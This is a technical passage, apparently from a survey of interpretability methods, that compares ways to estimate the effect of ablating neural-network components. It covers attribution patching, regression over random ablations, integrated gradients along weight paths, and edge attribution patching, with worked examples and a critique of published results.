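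The width of the plateau depended on the direction. For mixtures of two directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the plateau's edge with the curve xᵖ + yᵖ = 1, where x and y are the amounts of each direction, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau alone. An exponent of 2 would mean that only the overall size of the disturbance matters. They found an exponent of about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", in six models, and about 2 for random directions. With an exponent of 2.3 instead of 2, the sine of the angle has to be about 5% larger for an even mixture to leave the plateau. This difference is small, and for ablation the existence of the plateau matters more than its exact shape.

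Earlier work had found the same shape by moving between the activations of two different prompts. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), the output barely changes within large regions and then switches at a boundary. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and model size. One interpolation typically crosses a single boundary while hundreds or thousands of internal gates change sign, so a kink in one neuron can't explain the threshold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) attributes the robustness to layers that funnel disturbed activations back towards good regions, and finds distinct attracting basins that separate natural activations from synthetic ones with similar statistics.

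All three studies moved the residual stream directly. Removing one head or neuron usually moves it much less, so the whole path may lie on the plateau. The studies therefore make it plausible that single ablations understate what a joint ablation would do, but they don't show how often single ablations cross a threshold.

Some curves have the opposite shape, rising mostly at the start and then flattening, so extending the initial slope would overstate the effect. Sparse autoencoders provide an example. They rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions, called latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that dampening latents changed the output almost as much as ablating them.

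Twenty evenly spaced masks locate a threshold to within 0.05. If the loss crosses the level of interest only once, repeatedly halving the interval takes fewer runs, since five narrow it to about 0.03.

### How far gradient estimates are from measured effects

In an early comparison, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*) used both activation patching and attribution patching to score the connections between components of a small model that completes Python docstrings. The gradient estimates from attribution patching explained little of the variation in the effects measured by activation patching (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

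That conclusion is stronger than the two numbers support. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio is 1.02 here, so the estimates and the measured effects were about equally spread out. The slope is low because of scatter, and dividing every estimate by two would not reduce the scatter.

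For the worst outlier, Syed and colleagues also moved the connection's activation gradually from its original value to its value on the altered prompt. The model's preference for the right answer rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change. The other outliers they examined showed the same pattern.

Despite these errors, ranking connections by the gradient estimate worked better than a search based on activation patching for recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, on two of three tasks. A rough ranking can be enough to recover a circuit. Syed and colleagues did better still by using the estimates to discard most connections and then running the patching-based search on the rest.

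The error of attribution patching varies widely in newer measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The errors, summed over the neurons, were only 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects. The errors are larger for attention heads. Besides the large errors on the top five components described earlier, Zhang and Wang report a GPT-2 head for which the gradient estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by the estimate.

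Neurons are small components, so the Taylor expansion should have a smaller error for them. But the error measures also differ, and a total over thousands of neurons can look accurate even when a few have large errors. In GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80% of the error.

In their timings, the program could process many ablations in one batch, so measuring every neuron took 53 to 125 seconds per layer, depending on the task. Correcting just 256 neurons with a multi-step curvature method took 131 to 170 seconds. Part of that gap comes from how the programs were written, but at this scale measuring every neuron was faster and gave exact results.

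### Measuring the top candidates and testing for missed ones

When measuring every component would take too much compute, one can rank the components by the first-order estimate and measure them from the top down. For 10,000 components, measuring the top 500 takes about 504 forward passes in all. Kramár and colleagues found that this reached the components with the largest true effects using less compute than any of the gradient-free alternatives they tried.

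Zhang and Wang propose identifying doubtful estimates with a score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They suggest distrusting the estimates for components that score above 0.3. In Pythia-410M this rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is also awkward to use for choosing which components to measure directly, because each component needs its own curvature calculation, which takes more compute than ablating it.

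Measuring from the top down never reaches the components that saturation or cancellation has pushed to the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of the components that nobody measured:

1. Set aside the components already measured.
2. Form a random group by including each remaining component with probability p, ablate the whole group and record the effect.
3. Repeat this m times with new groups.
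4. For each component, subtract the average effect of the groups without it from the average effect of the groups that contain it.

If effects add up, the difference in step 4 estimates the component's own ablation effect, and every run contributes to the estimates for all components. The standard error of each estimate is then roughly √(S/m), where S is the sum of the squared effects of the components in the test. Suppose 9,000 components remain, each with an effect of +0.001 or −0.001, so that S = 0.009. After 2,000 runs, the standard error is 0.0021. If a missed component had an effect of 0.01, that effect would be almost five times the standard error. Measuring all 9,000 components individually would take more than four times as many runs.

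The formula also explains step 1. One known component with an effect of 1, left in the pool, would raise the standard error tenfold.

To turn the estimates into a guarantee, Kramár and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that some unmeasured component has an effect of at least θ. They then look for the smallest θ at which a Welch test, which compares the averages of two groups whose variances may differ, rejects that hypothesis for every component. In the example, the largest difference among 9,000 estimates would be about four standard errors by chance. Rejecting at the 99% level takes another 2.3 standard errors, so the researcher could rule out missed effects above about 0.013.

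The guarantee depends on additivity. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. In the redundant pair, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the estimate for each is p. Lowering p reduces this bias without raising the standard error in the formula. But it also leaves each component in fewer groups, so rounding and other noise that doesn't depend on group size affect the estimate more.

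The test takes relatively little compute when effects are averaged over many prompts, because each run can draw a new prompt as well as a new group. For a single prompt on which gradients are unreliable, Kramár and colleagues recommend fixed blocks. Dividing 10,000 components into 100 blocks and measuring every component in the five most influential blocks takes 600 runs. This method can miss a block if opposite effects within it cancel.

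### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

Each exact measurement also reveals the error of the corresponding gradient estimate. Guided-AP, the method that Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose, uses those errors to correct the components that it does not measure. On a single prompt, it has a budget of 256 measurements per layer and works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
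2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate into eight equal groups and draw a pilot sample of 64, eight from each.
3. Measure the pilot components exactly and take the median of their errors (measured effect minus estimate).
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

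The correction helps because errors on one prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, this was true of at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total effect on 30 prompts per task. The second method measures only the components with the largest estimates, in the same running time as Guided-AP.

| Task | Attribution patching | Measuring the largest | Guided-AP | Seconds per layer, Guided-AP | Seconds per layer, measuring all |
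|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 1.47% | 1.29% | 0.95% | 2.7 | 125 |
| Completing facts | 1.83% | 1.73% | 1.23% | 1.3 | 53 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% | 0.72% | 1.6 | 69 |

In the main experiment, with 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than the error from measuring the components with the largest estimates. The pilot has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on the name task.

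These gains come from reducing errors that were already small. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who wants only a shortlist benefits little from the correction. On subject–verb agreement, measuring 32 neurons brought the error below 1% in a third of the time that Guided-AP took.

Rounding also accounts for part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran the models in 32-bit arithmetic, and when they recomputed the final scores in 64-bit arithmetic, the advantage shrank to between 10% and 23%. This is probably because every measured effect subtracts the same intact score. A rounding error in that score shifts all the effects equally, and a correction shared by all the effects then removes this measurement error.

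Guided-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each attention head they had measured, and added each head's average error to its estimated mean effect on new prompts. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. For the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were large, and errors there may not be typical. Where the correction works, they project that it makes up for the compute used on the initial measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. In shorter analyses, it is better to use that compute for more measurements.

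### Ablating random groups and fitting a regression

Everything so far aims at the effect of removing one component. COAR (component attribution via regression), the method of Shah and colleagues, aims to predict what happens when many disappear together. For one example, such as an image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the components.
2. Ablate the whole subset by setting its parameters to zero, and record the network's output. For classifiers this is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other.
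3. Repeat m times.
4. Fit a linear regression, output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N, where each mask is 0 or 1.

The coefficient wᵢ is component i's score. Adding the scores of the components left intact predicts the output for an untested subset. Shah and colleagues applied this method to three image classifiers.

| Network | Components | Fraction ablated | Runs | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
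| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

COAR therefore doesn't save forward passes compared with single ablations. At these ratios, 10,000 components would need between 24,000 and 217,000 passes. Shah and colleagues found that COAR still beat the methods they compared it with when they used 2 to 5 times fewer runs. Each ablated network can also process many examples in one batch.

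The extra runs improve predictions of joint ablations. On new random subsets of 5% of ResNet-50's components, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs. Adding up exactly measured single effects gave 0.34, the best result among the four alternatives. Those measurements correctly give the effect of ablating each component alone, but their sums predict joint ablations poorly because the components interact. In ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the test subsets contained 10% of the components, the fraction used for fitting, and 0.68 when they contained 15%.

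A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise from fitting 22,720 coefficients to 100,000 runs, and some is interaction between components that no linear formula can express. The scores were still good enough to choose useful ablations. Removing eight components selected with them lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Shah and colleagues report that COAR also predicted the outputs of the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

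When components interact, each component's coefficient is its average effect over networks in which a fraction α of the other components is missing. In the redundant pair, for example, the loss is 1 when both components are removed and 0 otherwise. If each is removed independently with probability α, the best linear fit gives each component a coefficient of α.

| Fraction ablated | Effect credited to each | Predicted loss, one removed | Predicted loss, both removed |
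|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| True loss | | 0 | 1 |

Unlike single ablations, the regression shows that both components matter. But the size of its scores depends on the fraction of components the researcher chose to ablate, so scores fitted at different fractions are not comparable. At 5% or 10%, the regression also badly underpredicts the loss from removing both components, because few runs in the fitting data remove both.

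Choosing subsets of exactly the same size creates another ambiguity. The masks then all sum to the same number, so adding any constant to all the coefficients and adjusting b to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged. Differences between coefficients are still meaningful, but their common level is not unless the fit also includes runs at other fractions, such as the intact network. This doesn't affect the correlations that Shah and colleagues report, because they compare subsets of one size at a time.

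The regression could include a term for every pair of components, but 10,000 components form almost 50 million pairs. If each run ablates a random 10% of the components, both members of a given pair are ablated in only about 1% of the runs. Pair terms are practical for a few dozen components selected by an earlier screen, but for those it is simpler to ablate each pair and measure the loss.

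## Integrating gradients along the path from intact to ablated weights

Integrating the gradient along a component's path from intact to ablated gives the same total effect as ablating the component directly, but also divides that total among the individual weights. Like a Taylor estimate, the method needs only gradients, but it takes them at masks ranging from 1 (intact) to 0 (ablated).

### From slopes to the ablation effect

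By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a function's change between two points is the integral of its slope between them. For the loss ℓ(m) of a network in which one component has mask m, this gives

ℓ(0) − ℓ(1) = −∫₀¹ ℓ′(m) dm.

Because the path has length 1, the integral equals the average slope along it. The first-order Taylor estimate, −ℓ′(1), uses the slope at the intact network instead. The integral is exact for a curve of any shape, provided that the loss is continuous and is differentiable except at isolated mask values, so a few kinks from ReLU functions don't make it inexact.

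For the component whose output was a third too large, the loss is (4m − 3)². Its slope is 8(4m − 3), which falls from 8 at the intact network (m = 1) to −24 at removal (m = 0) and averages −8. Since m decreases by 1, the integral gives the true effect of 8, whereas the Taylor estimate gave −8.

To divide the effect among weights, let the baseline be zero, so that the component's weights at mask m are m·w. Write gᵢ(m) for the gradient of the loss with respect to weight i at that point. The slope ℓ′(m), the directional derivative of the loss along w, is again the sum of wᵢgᵢ(m) over all the weights. Putting this sum into the integral gives

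ℓ(0) − ℓ(1) = Σᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = −wᵢ ∫₀¹ gᵢ(m) dm.

The number sᵢ is the *integrated gradients* score of weight i, and *completeness* is the property that the scores sum to the ablation effect. If the weights move to baseline values bᵢ other than zero, the factor −wᵢ becomes bᵢ − wᵢ. If the baseline is a mean activation, the path must also gradually add the correction to the layer's bias, and this correction needs its own gradient and score, or the sum will miss part of the effect.

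*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The path runs from a baseline input, for example a black image, to the real one. The paper's motivating example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The average gradient along the path is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the correct increase of 1. The same proof of completeness works for weights.

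### The split depends on the path

Suppose the output of 4 in the example comes from two weights, 3 and 1, each multiplying an input of 1. The gradient for each weight is 2(4m − 3), which averages −2 along the path, so their scores are 6 and 2. Other paths between the same intact and ablated weights give different scores.

| Path | Score of weight 3 | Score of weight 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shrink together | 6 | 2 | 8 |
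| Weight 3 goes first, then weight 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Weight 1 goes first, then weight 3 | 9 | −1 | 8 |

If the weights are removed one at a time, the first one removed gets its ordinary single-ablation effect, which is 3 for the larger weight and −1 for the smaller one. Removing the smaller weight alone would therefore improve the loss, yet it scores +2 on the straight path. This is because the component is too weak for most of that path, so reducing either weight further makes the loss worse. An integrated gradients score is a share of the effect of removing the whole component, and it can have the opposite sign from the effect of removing that one weight.

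Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line because it gives equal scores to variables that play identical roles. If both weights were 2, instead of 3 and 1, the straight path would score each at 4, while removing them one after the other would score the first at 0 and the second at 8. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path-based methods satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness.

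Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this second claim is false as stated. Its proof comes from an economic theory of cost sharing, which assumes that greater demand never lowers a project's cost. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks without an additional axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite Lerma and Lucas, who found other single paths that satisfy all the axioms. Completeness still holds, but the axioms don't single out the straight line.

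### The procedure

For one component with a zero baseline, the calculation is:

1. Choose a batch of data and a number of points N.
2. Set the component's mask to each midpoint in turn: m = 0.5/N, 1.5/N, and so on up to (N − 0.5)/N.
3. At each mask, run the network forwards and backwards on the same batch, and add the gradient with respect to the component's weights to a running sum.
4. Divide the sum by N and multiply each weight's average gradient by minus that weight.
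5. Add up the scores and compare the total with the ablation effect, measured directly on the same batch.

The gradient in step 3 is with respect to m·w, the weights the network actually uses, but it is easy to differentiate with respect to w by mistake. If a program stores w, multiplies it by m and differentiates with respect to w, the chain rule multiplies every gradient by an extra factor of m. In the example above, the scores would then sum to 4/3 instead of 8.

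The forward passes also give the loss at every mask, so the loss curve comes at no extra cost.

### Numerical error

The choice of points matters most when the slope differs greatly between the two ends. When both masks in the redundant pair fall together to m, the loss is max(0, 1 − 2m)². The slope is zero for masks above one half, then steepens to −4 at full removal. The true effect is 1, and five points give these estimates:

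| Masks | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (midpoints) | 0.96 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 (includes only the intact end) | 0.64 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (includes only the ablated end) | 1.44 |

A sum that includes only one end of the path is off by roughly the difference between the two end slopes divided by 2N, which is 0.4 here. With twenty points, the two one-sided sums give 0.90 and 1.10, and the midpoints give exactly 1. The average of the two one-sided sums is the trapezoidal rule, which gives 1.04 with five intervals. For smooth curves, doubling the number of points cuts the errors of the midpoint and trapezoidal rules to about a quarter. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-sided formula that includes the real input, which corresponds to the intact network, but not the baseline.

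"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true difference, though it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because that model was highly nonlinear. The paper recommends comparing the sum with the measured difference and adding steps if the two disagree.

This comparison tests only the integration. In the two-weight example, the scores from each of the three paths sum to 8, so all three paths would pass, even though they differ on whether the smaller weight helps. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, because errors in different weights' scores can cancel. Doubling N and checking whether the individual scores change is a better test of their accuracy.

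With the trapezoidal rule, the comparison can also show which interval an error comes from, because the loss and the gradient are available at the same masks. In the redundant pair with five intervals, the loss rises by 0.04 between masks 0.6 and 0.4, but the gradients give an estimate of 0.08. The estimate is exact for the other four intervals, so any additional points should go between 0.4 and 0.6.

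A single gradient at the midpoint gives the exact effect if the loss is quadratic along the path. For the loss (4m − 3)², the slope at m = 0.5 is −8, which gives the correct effect of 8 using the same three units of compute as the first-order estimate. But for the redundant pair, the slope at m = 0.5 is zero, so the estimate misses the effect completely.

### The cost on a component's own path

On a component's own path, the sum of the scores approximates the effect of ablating it, which one extra forward pass measures exactly. In the running comparison, each point on the path takes one forward and one backward pass, or 3 units, so 20 points for each of 10,000 components take 600,000 units. Ablating each component once takes about 10,000. The integral also has numerical error, so there is no reason to use it for the total effect.

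Integrating gradients along the path can be worthwhile when the researcher wants a breakdown by weight. For a matrix with a million weights, computing gradients at twenty points takes 60 units of compute and scores every weight, while ablating each weight separately would take a million forward passes. However, the scores divide up the effect of removing the whole matrix, so they don't measure the effect of removing each weight alone. The method can also be worthwhile when many components shrink together along the path, because one set of gradients can then score them all.

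### SInGE: integrating gradient norms to prune neurons

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, applied the idea to pruning image classifiers. They argue that a neuron can have a small gradient at its current weights and a much larger one after those weights shrink. When they decayed five randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers, the gradients of some rose markedly as the weights shrank.

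Their method shrinks a neuron's weight vector W by a constant factor μ at each step, so the masks are 1, μ, μ², and so on. At every step it multiplies the length of the shrunken vector by the length of the gradient, and it adds up the products:

score = Σₛ ‖μˢW‖ · ‖∇F(μˢW)‖.

F is the network's output, not the loss. For their smaller networks, Yvinec and colleagues set μ to 0.95, so the mask μˢ is 0.36 after 20 steps and takes 90 steps to fall below 0.01, with the points closer together near zero. Each step covers a distance of (1 − μ)‖μˢW‖, so the factor ‖μˢW‖ weights each point in proportion to the length of path it represents. The score therefore approximates the integral of the gradient's norm along the path, up to the constant factor 1 − μ. They also tried a version without ‖μˢW‖, which gives the gradients near zero far more weight than a true integral would.

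The algorithm prunes the layers in order, from first to last. Within a layer, it scores every neuron, deletes the one with the lowest score, fine-tunes the whole network (trains it a little further), then scores the remaining neurons again. This is the order in the pseudocode, but according to the accompanying text, fine-tuning happens after each finished layer.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after pruning by each criterion. The intact network scores 93.46%.

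| Criterion | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Length of the gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Product of the two | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Sum of gradient lengths along the path | 93.01% | 91.90% | 77.20% |
| Integrated product (SInGE) | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

At 85% removal, nearly all of the improvement over the plain gradient comes from multiplying by the size of the weights, which adds 62 points, while integrating adds another 2.5. The plain gradient is a weak baseline because a first-order estimate of removal also multiplies by the weight. A fairer baseline is the length of the gradient times the length of the weights.

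At 90% removal, integrating has a large apparent advantage, with 85.38% accuracy against 10.00%, which is the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Yvinec and colleagues label these results as obtained without fine-tuning, but 85.38% reappears in a second experiment, which compares fine-tuning schedules, as the accuracy after 1,000 training steps spread through the pruning. The 77.20% also reappears there, as the accuracy after 1,000 steps taken once pruning had finished. Yvinec and colleagues do not explain either match. The results at 85% removal have no such duplicates, since the corresponding runs with 1,000 steps scored 93.18% and 92.59%.

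The 90% results for the two integrated criteria therefore probably include fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the other three criteria received any. Fine-tuning matters a great deal at this level of pruning. Increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 steps raised accuracy from 85.38% to 90.02% when it alternated with pruning, and from 77.2% to 86.39% when it came afterwards. The 75-point gap is thus poor evidence about the criterion alone. The 85% results are better evidence and show a modest gain.

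Recomputing the scores after each deletion may also account for some of SInGE's success. Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning worked significantly worse when they computed the scores once on the intact network than when they kept updating them, even if they measured the effects of deletion directly. In a ResNet-101, removing 10,000 neurons in a single step gave an error 0.68 points higher than removing them gradually.

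SInGE also follows a separate path for each neuron, so it too takes more compute than direct measurement. Sixty steps of decay take about 180 units per neuron, while measuring the effect of deleting the neuron takes one. Yvinec and colleagues do not compare their score with this measurement, so their experiments do not show whether direct measurement would have pruned just as well.

### Why integrating norms gives at best a bound

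A norm, or length, has no sign and no direction, and both matter for an ablation effect. For the loss, the relation between the effect and the integrated norm is

|ℓ(0) − ℓ(1)| ≤ ∫₀¹ |w·g(m)| dm ≤ ‖w‖ ∫₀¹ ‖g(m)‖ dm.

The first inequality discards the sign of the slope, so rises and falls in the loss add up instead of cancelling. In the example with weights 3 and 1, the loss falls by 1 and then rises by 9, so the effect is 8 but the total movement is 10.

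The second inequality discards the angle between the weights and the gradient. Only the gradient's component along w changes the loss on this path, but the norm includes every component. This raises the bound in the example from 10 to 11.2.

The bound can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose a second component has weights 1 and −1 on the same two inputs of 1, and its target output is also 3. Its output is 0 at every mask, so removing it changes nothing. But the gradient has length 8.5 all along the path and the weight vector has length 1.4, so the integrated norm is 12. This score ranks it above a component whose removal has an effect of 8.

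SInGE's sum is not quite a bound either. It stops before the mask reaches zero, and it takes the gradient at the start of each step, which makes the total too low if the gradient grows as the weights shrink. Because SInGE uses the gradient of the network's output, its score relates to the change in the output, which may raise or lower the loss.

A criterion that ignores signs is still useful for pruning. A neuron whose gradients stay small along the whole path is safe to remove, because the score is an upper bound on the size of the effect, and that bound is near zero. A high score is much less informative, since it may come from a large effect, from changes that cancel, or from gradients that don't point along the path.

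### Weight paths in language models

Few recent studies integrate gradients over the weights of language models, and the clearest examples come from compression and fine-tuning rather than ablation or interpretability. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which moves it to a nearby permitted value. The path runs from the original weights to the quantised ones, so the mathematics is the same as for ablation except for the end point.

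When Hu and colleagues quantised Llama 3.2 1B to four bits, the loss rose by 0.100. The first-order Taylor term was 0.0009 and the second-order term was −0.00006, so the estimated increase was too small by a factor of about 120. They concluded that the Taylor expansion is valid only very close to the original weights.

Their own measurements suggest a different explanation. They also moved the weights only a fraction of the way from intact to ablated and recorded the loss. The table gives the changes in loss in millionths. Its last column is the change in loss that the first-order term leaves unexplained, divided by the square of the fraction.

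| Fraction of the path | First-order estimate | Measured change | Unexplained part ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 892 | 100,000 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 89.2 | 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 44.6 | 273 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 8.92 | 18.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.005 | 4.46 | 6.68 | 0.089 |

The last column is almost constant, so the loss is close to quadratic along the whole path. A second-order estimate using the curvature at 1% of the distance would have predicted 0.093 for the full change, only 7% too low. The error comes mainly from the curvature that Hu and colleagues calculated. They approximated the Hessian by minus an average of products of gradients, so their second-order term could never be positive, and its magnitude was also too small by a factor of more than a thousand. The first-order estimate does fail, as expected when training has brought the average slope close to zero.

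The path integral came close to the measured increase of 0.1024 on one dataset, predicting 0.1032, 0.1028 and 0.1026 with 8, 16 and 32 intervals. The sum that Hu and colleagues print includes the quantised endpoint but not the intact one. On a nearly quadratic curve with eight intervals, that sum should overshoot by about 0.012, so for these figures they probably used a rule that weights the two endpoints more evenly.

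Hu and colleagues take absolute values when scoring individual weights. They describe the sum of these scores as an approximate upper bound, but it is very loose. Multiplying the average score for each first-layer matrix by its number of weights, then adding the results, gives about 3.3 for that layer alone. The measured increase for all sixteen layers together was 0.10.

The scores nevertheless identify useful weights. Restoring the top-scoring 0.05% of weights to full precision lowered the quantised model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.80 to 10.65. The unquantised model's perplexity is 9.75, so this reversed a seventh of the increase caused by quantisation. Hu and colleagues did not test restoring the same number of weights chosen by gradient times change, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from integrating.

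*IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight path to give more rank to the layers that need it during LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA adapts a model by adding a low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix. The path scales this added matrix from zero to its full size, connecting the original model with the fine-tuned one. To save compute, the method samples one random interior point on the path for each training batch. *FT-MDT* (2025) also cites integrated gradients as an inspiration for allocating rank and notes the overhead of evaluating many points.

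Random points are a good way to estimate the integral when the analysis already runs over many batches. Each batch gets its own mask, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the average over batches approaches the integral without extra passes. Random points are inefficient for a fixed batch. In the redundant pair, the average over 100 random masks has a standard error of 0.13, while five midpoints were off by 0.04.

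The formula that Cui and colleagues print departs from this scheme. It adds the gradients at both ends to the gradient at the sampled point, but weights the sampled point by only 1/N, even though it represents N − 1 interior points. If the gradient is constant and N is 20, the score is a tenth of the true integral. Scaling every score by the same factor would not change the ranking, but the formula also puts half of the total weight on the two ends, where the trapezoidal rule would put a twentieth. They report better accuracy after fine-tuning than with a method that scores by gradient times weight, but this is only indirect evidence about the integral.

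*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) prunes a language model by scoring individual weights with a first-order estimate, on examples of a behaviour to suppress and on examples of behaviours to preserve. It protects the weights that matter most for the behaviours to preserve and removes those with the highest scores on the behaviour to suppress. It computes all the scores on the original model and removes all the selected weights at once, a limitation the paper discusses.

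Integrating along the path of that joint removal would require knowing which weights to remove before scoring them. Hu and colleagues face the same difficulty because their path ends at the quantised weights. They first quantise the model using a conventional score, then integrate along the path to that quantised model and restore the weights with the largest integrated scores. The same two stages would work for pruning. One would choose a provisional set of weights by a first-order score, integrate along the path that removes them, and put back those with the largest integrated scores.

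## Scoring many components from one shared path

A single backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every mask, so if all the masks decrease together along one shared path, one set of runs can score every component. In the running comparison, a forward and a backward pass at each of 20 points take 60 units of compute for all 10,000 components, compared with 600,000 if each component has its own path.

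Write L(m₁, …, m_N) for the loss as a function of all the masks. The shared-path score of component i is

sᵢ = −∫₀¹ ∂L/∂mᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt.

By completeness, the scores sum to L(0, …, 0) − L(1, …, 1), the effect of removing every component on the path at once.

### What a shared-path score measures

For the redundant pair, the loss is max(0, 1 − m₁ − m₂)². When both masks equal t, the derivative with respect to either one is −2(1 − 2t) for t below one half and zero above it. Integrating gives each component a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to the joint effect of 1, which Taylor estimates and single ablations both miss. However, neither score matches the effect of ablating that component alone, which is 0.

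The same score can also come from the opposite arrangement. Suppose the task needs both components, and the loss is 1 − m₁m₂.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shared-path score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both components are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A component with a perfect backup and one that the network needs can both score 0.5. The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. If the loss is quadratic in the masks, a component's shared-path score equals its own ablation effect plus half the sum of its interactions with all the other components on the path. In the table, this gives 0 + ½ for the component with a backup and 1 − ½ for the one the network needs. With 10,000 components, each score includes half the sum of 9,999 interactions, which may be larger than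 the component's own effect.

Economists call this way of dividing a total Aumann–Shapley pricing. It is related to the Shapley value, which is the average rise in loss when a component is removed, taken over all orders of removal. In the redundant pair, the first removal leaves the loss unchanged and the second raises it by 1, so each component scores 0.5 on average. Aumann–Shapley pricing instead cuts every component into many thin slices and removes the slices in random order. About the same fraction of each component remains at any moment, so the network stays close to the shared path. The two rules agree for quadratic losses. In the earlier example with weights of 3 and 1, averaging the scores from the two orders of removal gives 6 and 2, the same scores as on the straight path.

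A shared-path score is a component's share of the damage from removing a particular set, so it changes with the set. If ten components can each do the whole task alone, each gets a score of 0.1. Each would rank below a component with no backup and an effect of 0.2, even though the ten together matter five times as much. Such scores suit a researcher who intends to remove the whole set and wants to divide up the damage. Ablating a single component is a better way to learn what happens when only that component is removed.

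The shared path also passes through networks that behave very differently from the intact one. In a chain of twelve linear layers, setting every mask to 0.9 leaves only 28% of the signal (0.9¹²). Transformers lose less because they have connections that bypass each layer, but lowering every mask to zero still destroys the model. Most networks on the path may then predict no better than chance, and their gradients carry little information about the intact network. Methods for language models mostly avoid this by moving between two similar prompts.

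### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

The standard shared-path method for language models comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It scores the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491 if the components are attention heads and blocks of neurons. Each connection carries the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. The method, EAP-IG, needs a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". It works as follows:

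1. Run the network on both prompts and store each component's clean output z_u and corrupted output z′_u.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text at the network's input. At step k of m, the blend is a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted embeddings to the clean ones.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards on each blend, and record the gradient of the loss with respect to every component's input.
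4. Average the gradients over the m steps.
5. Score the connection from u to v as (z′_u − z_u) · (average gradient at the input of v).

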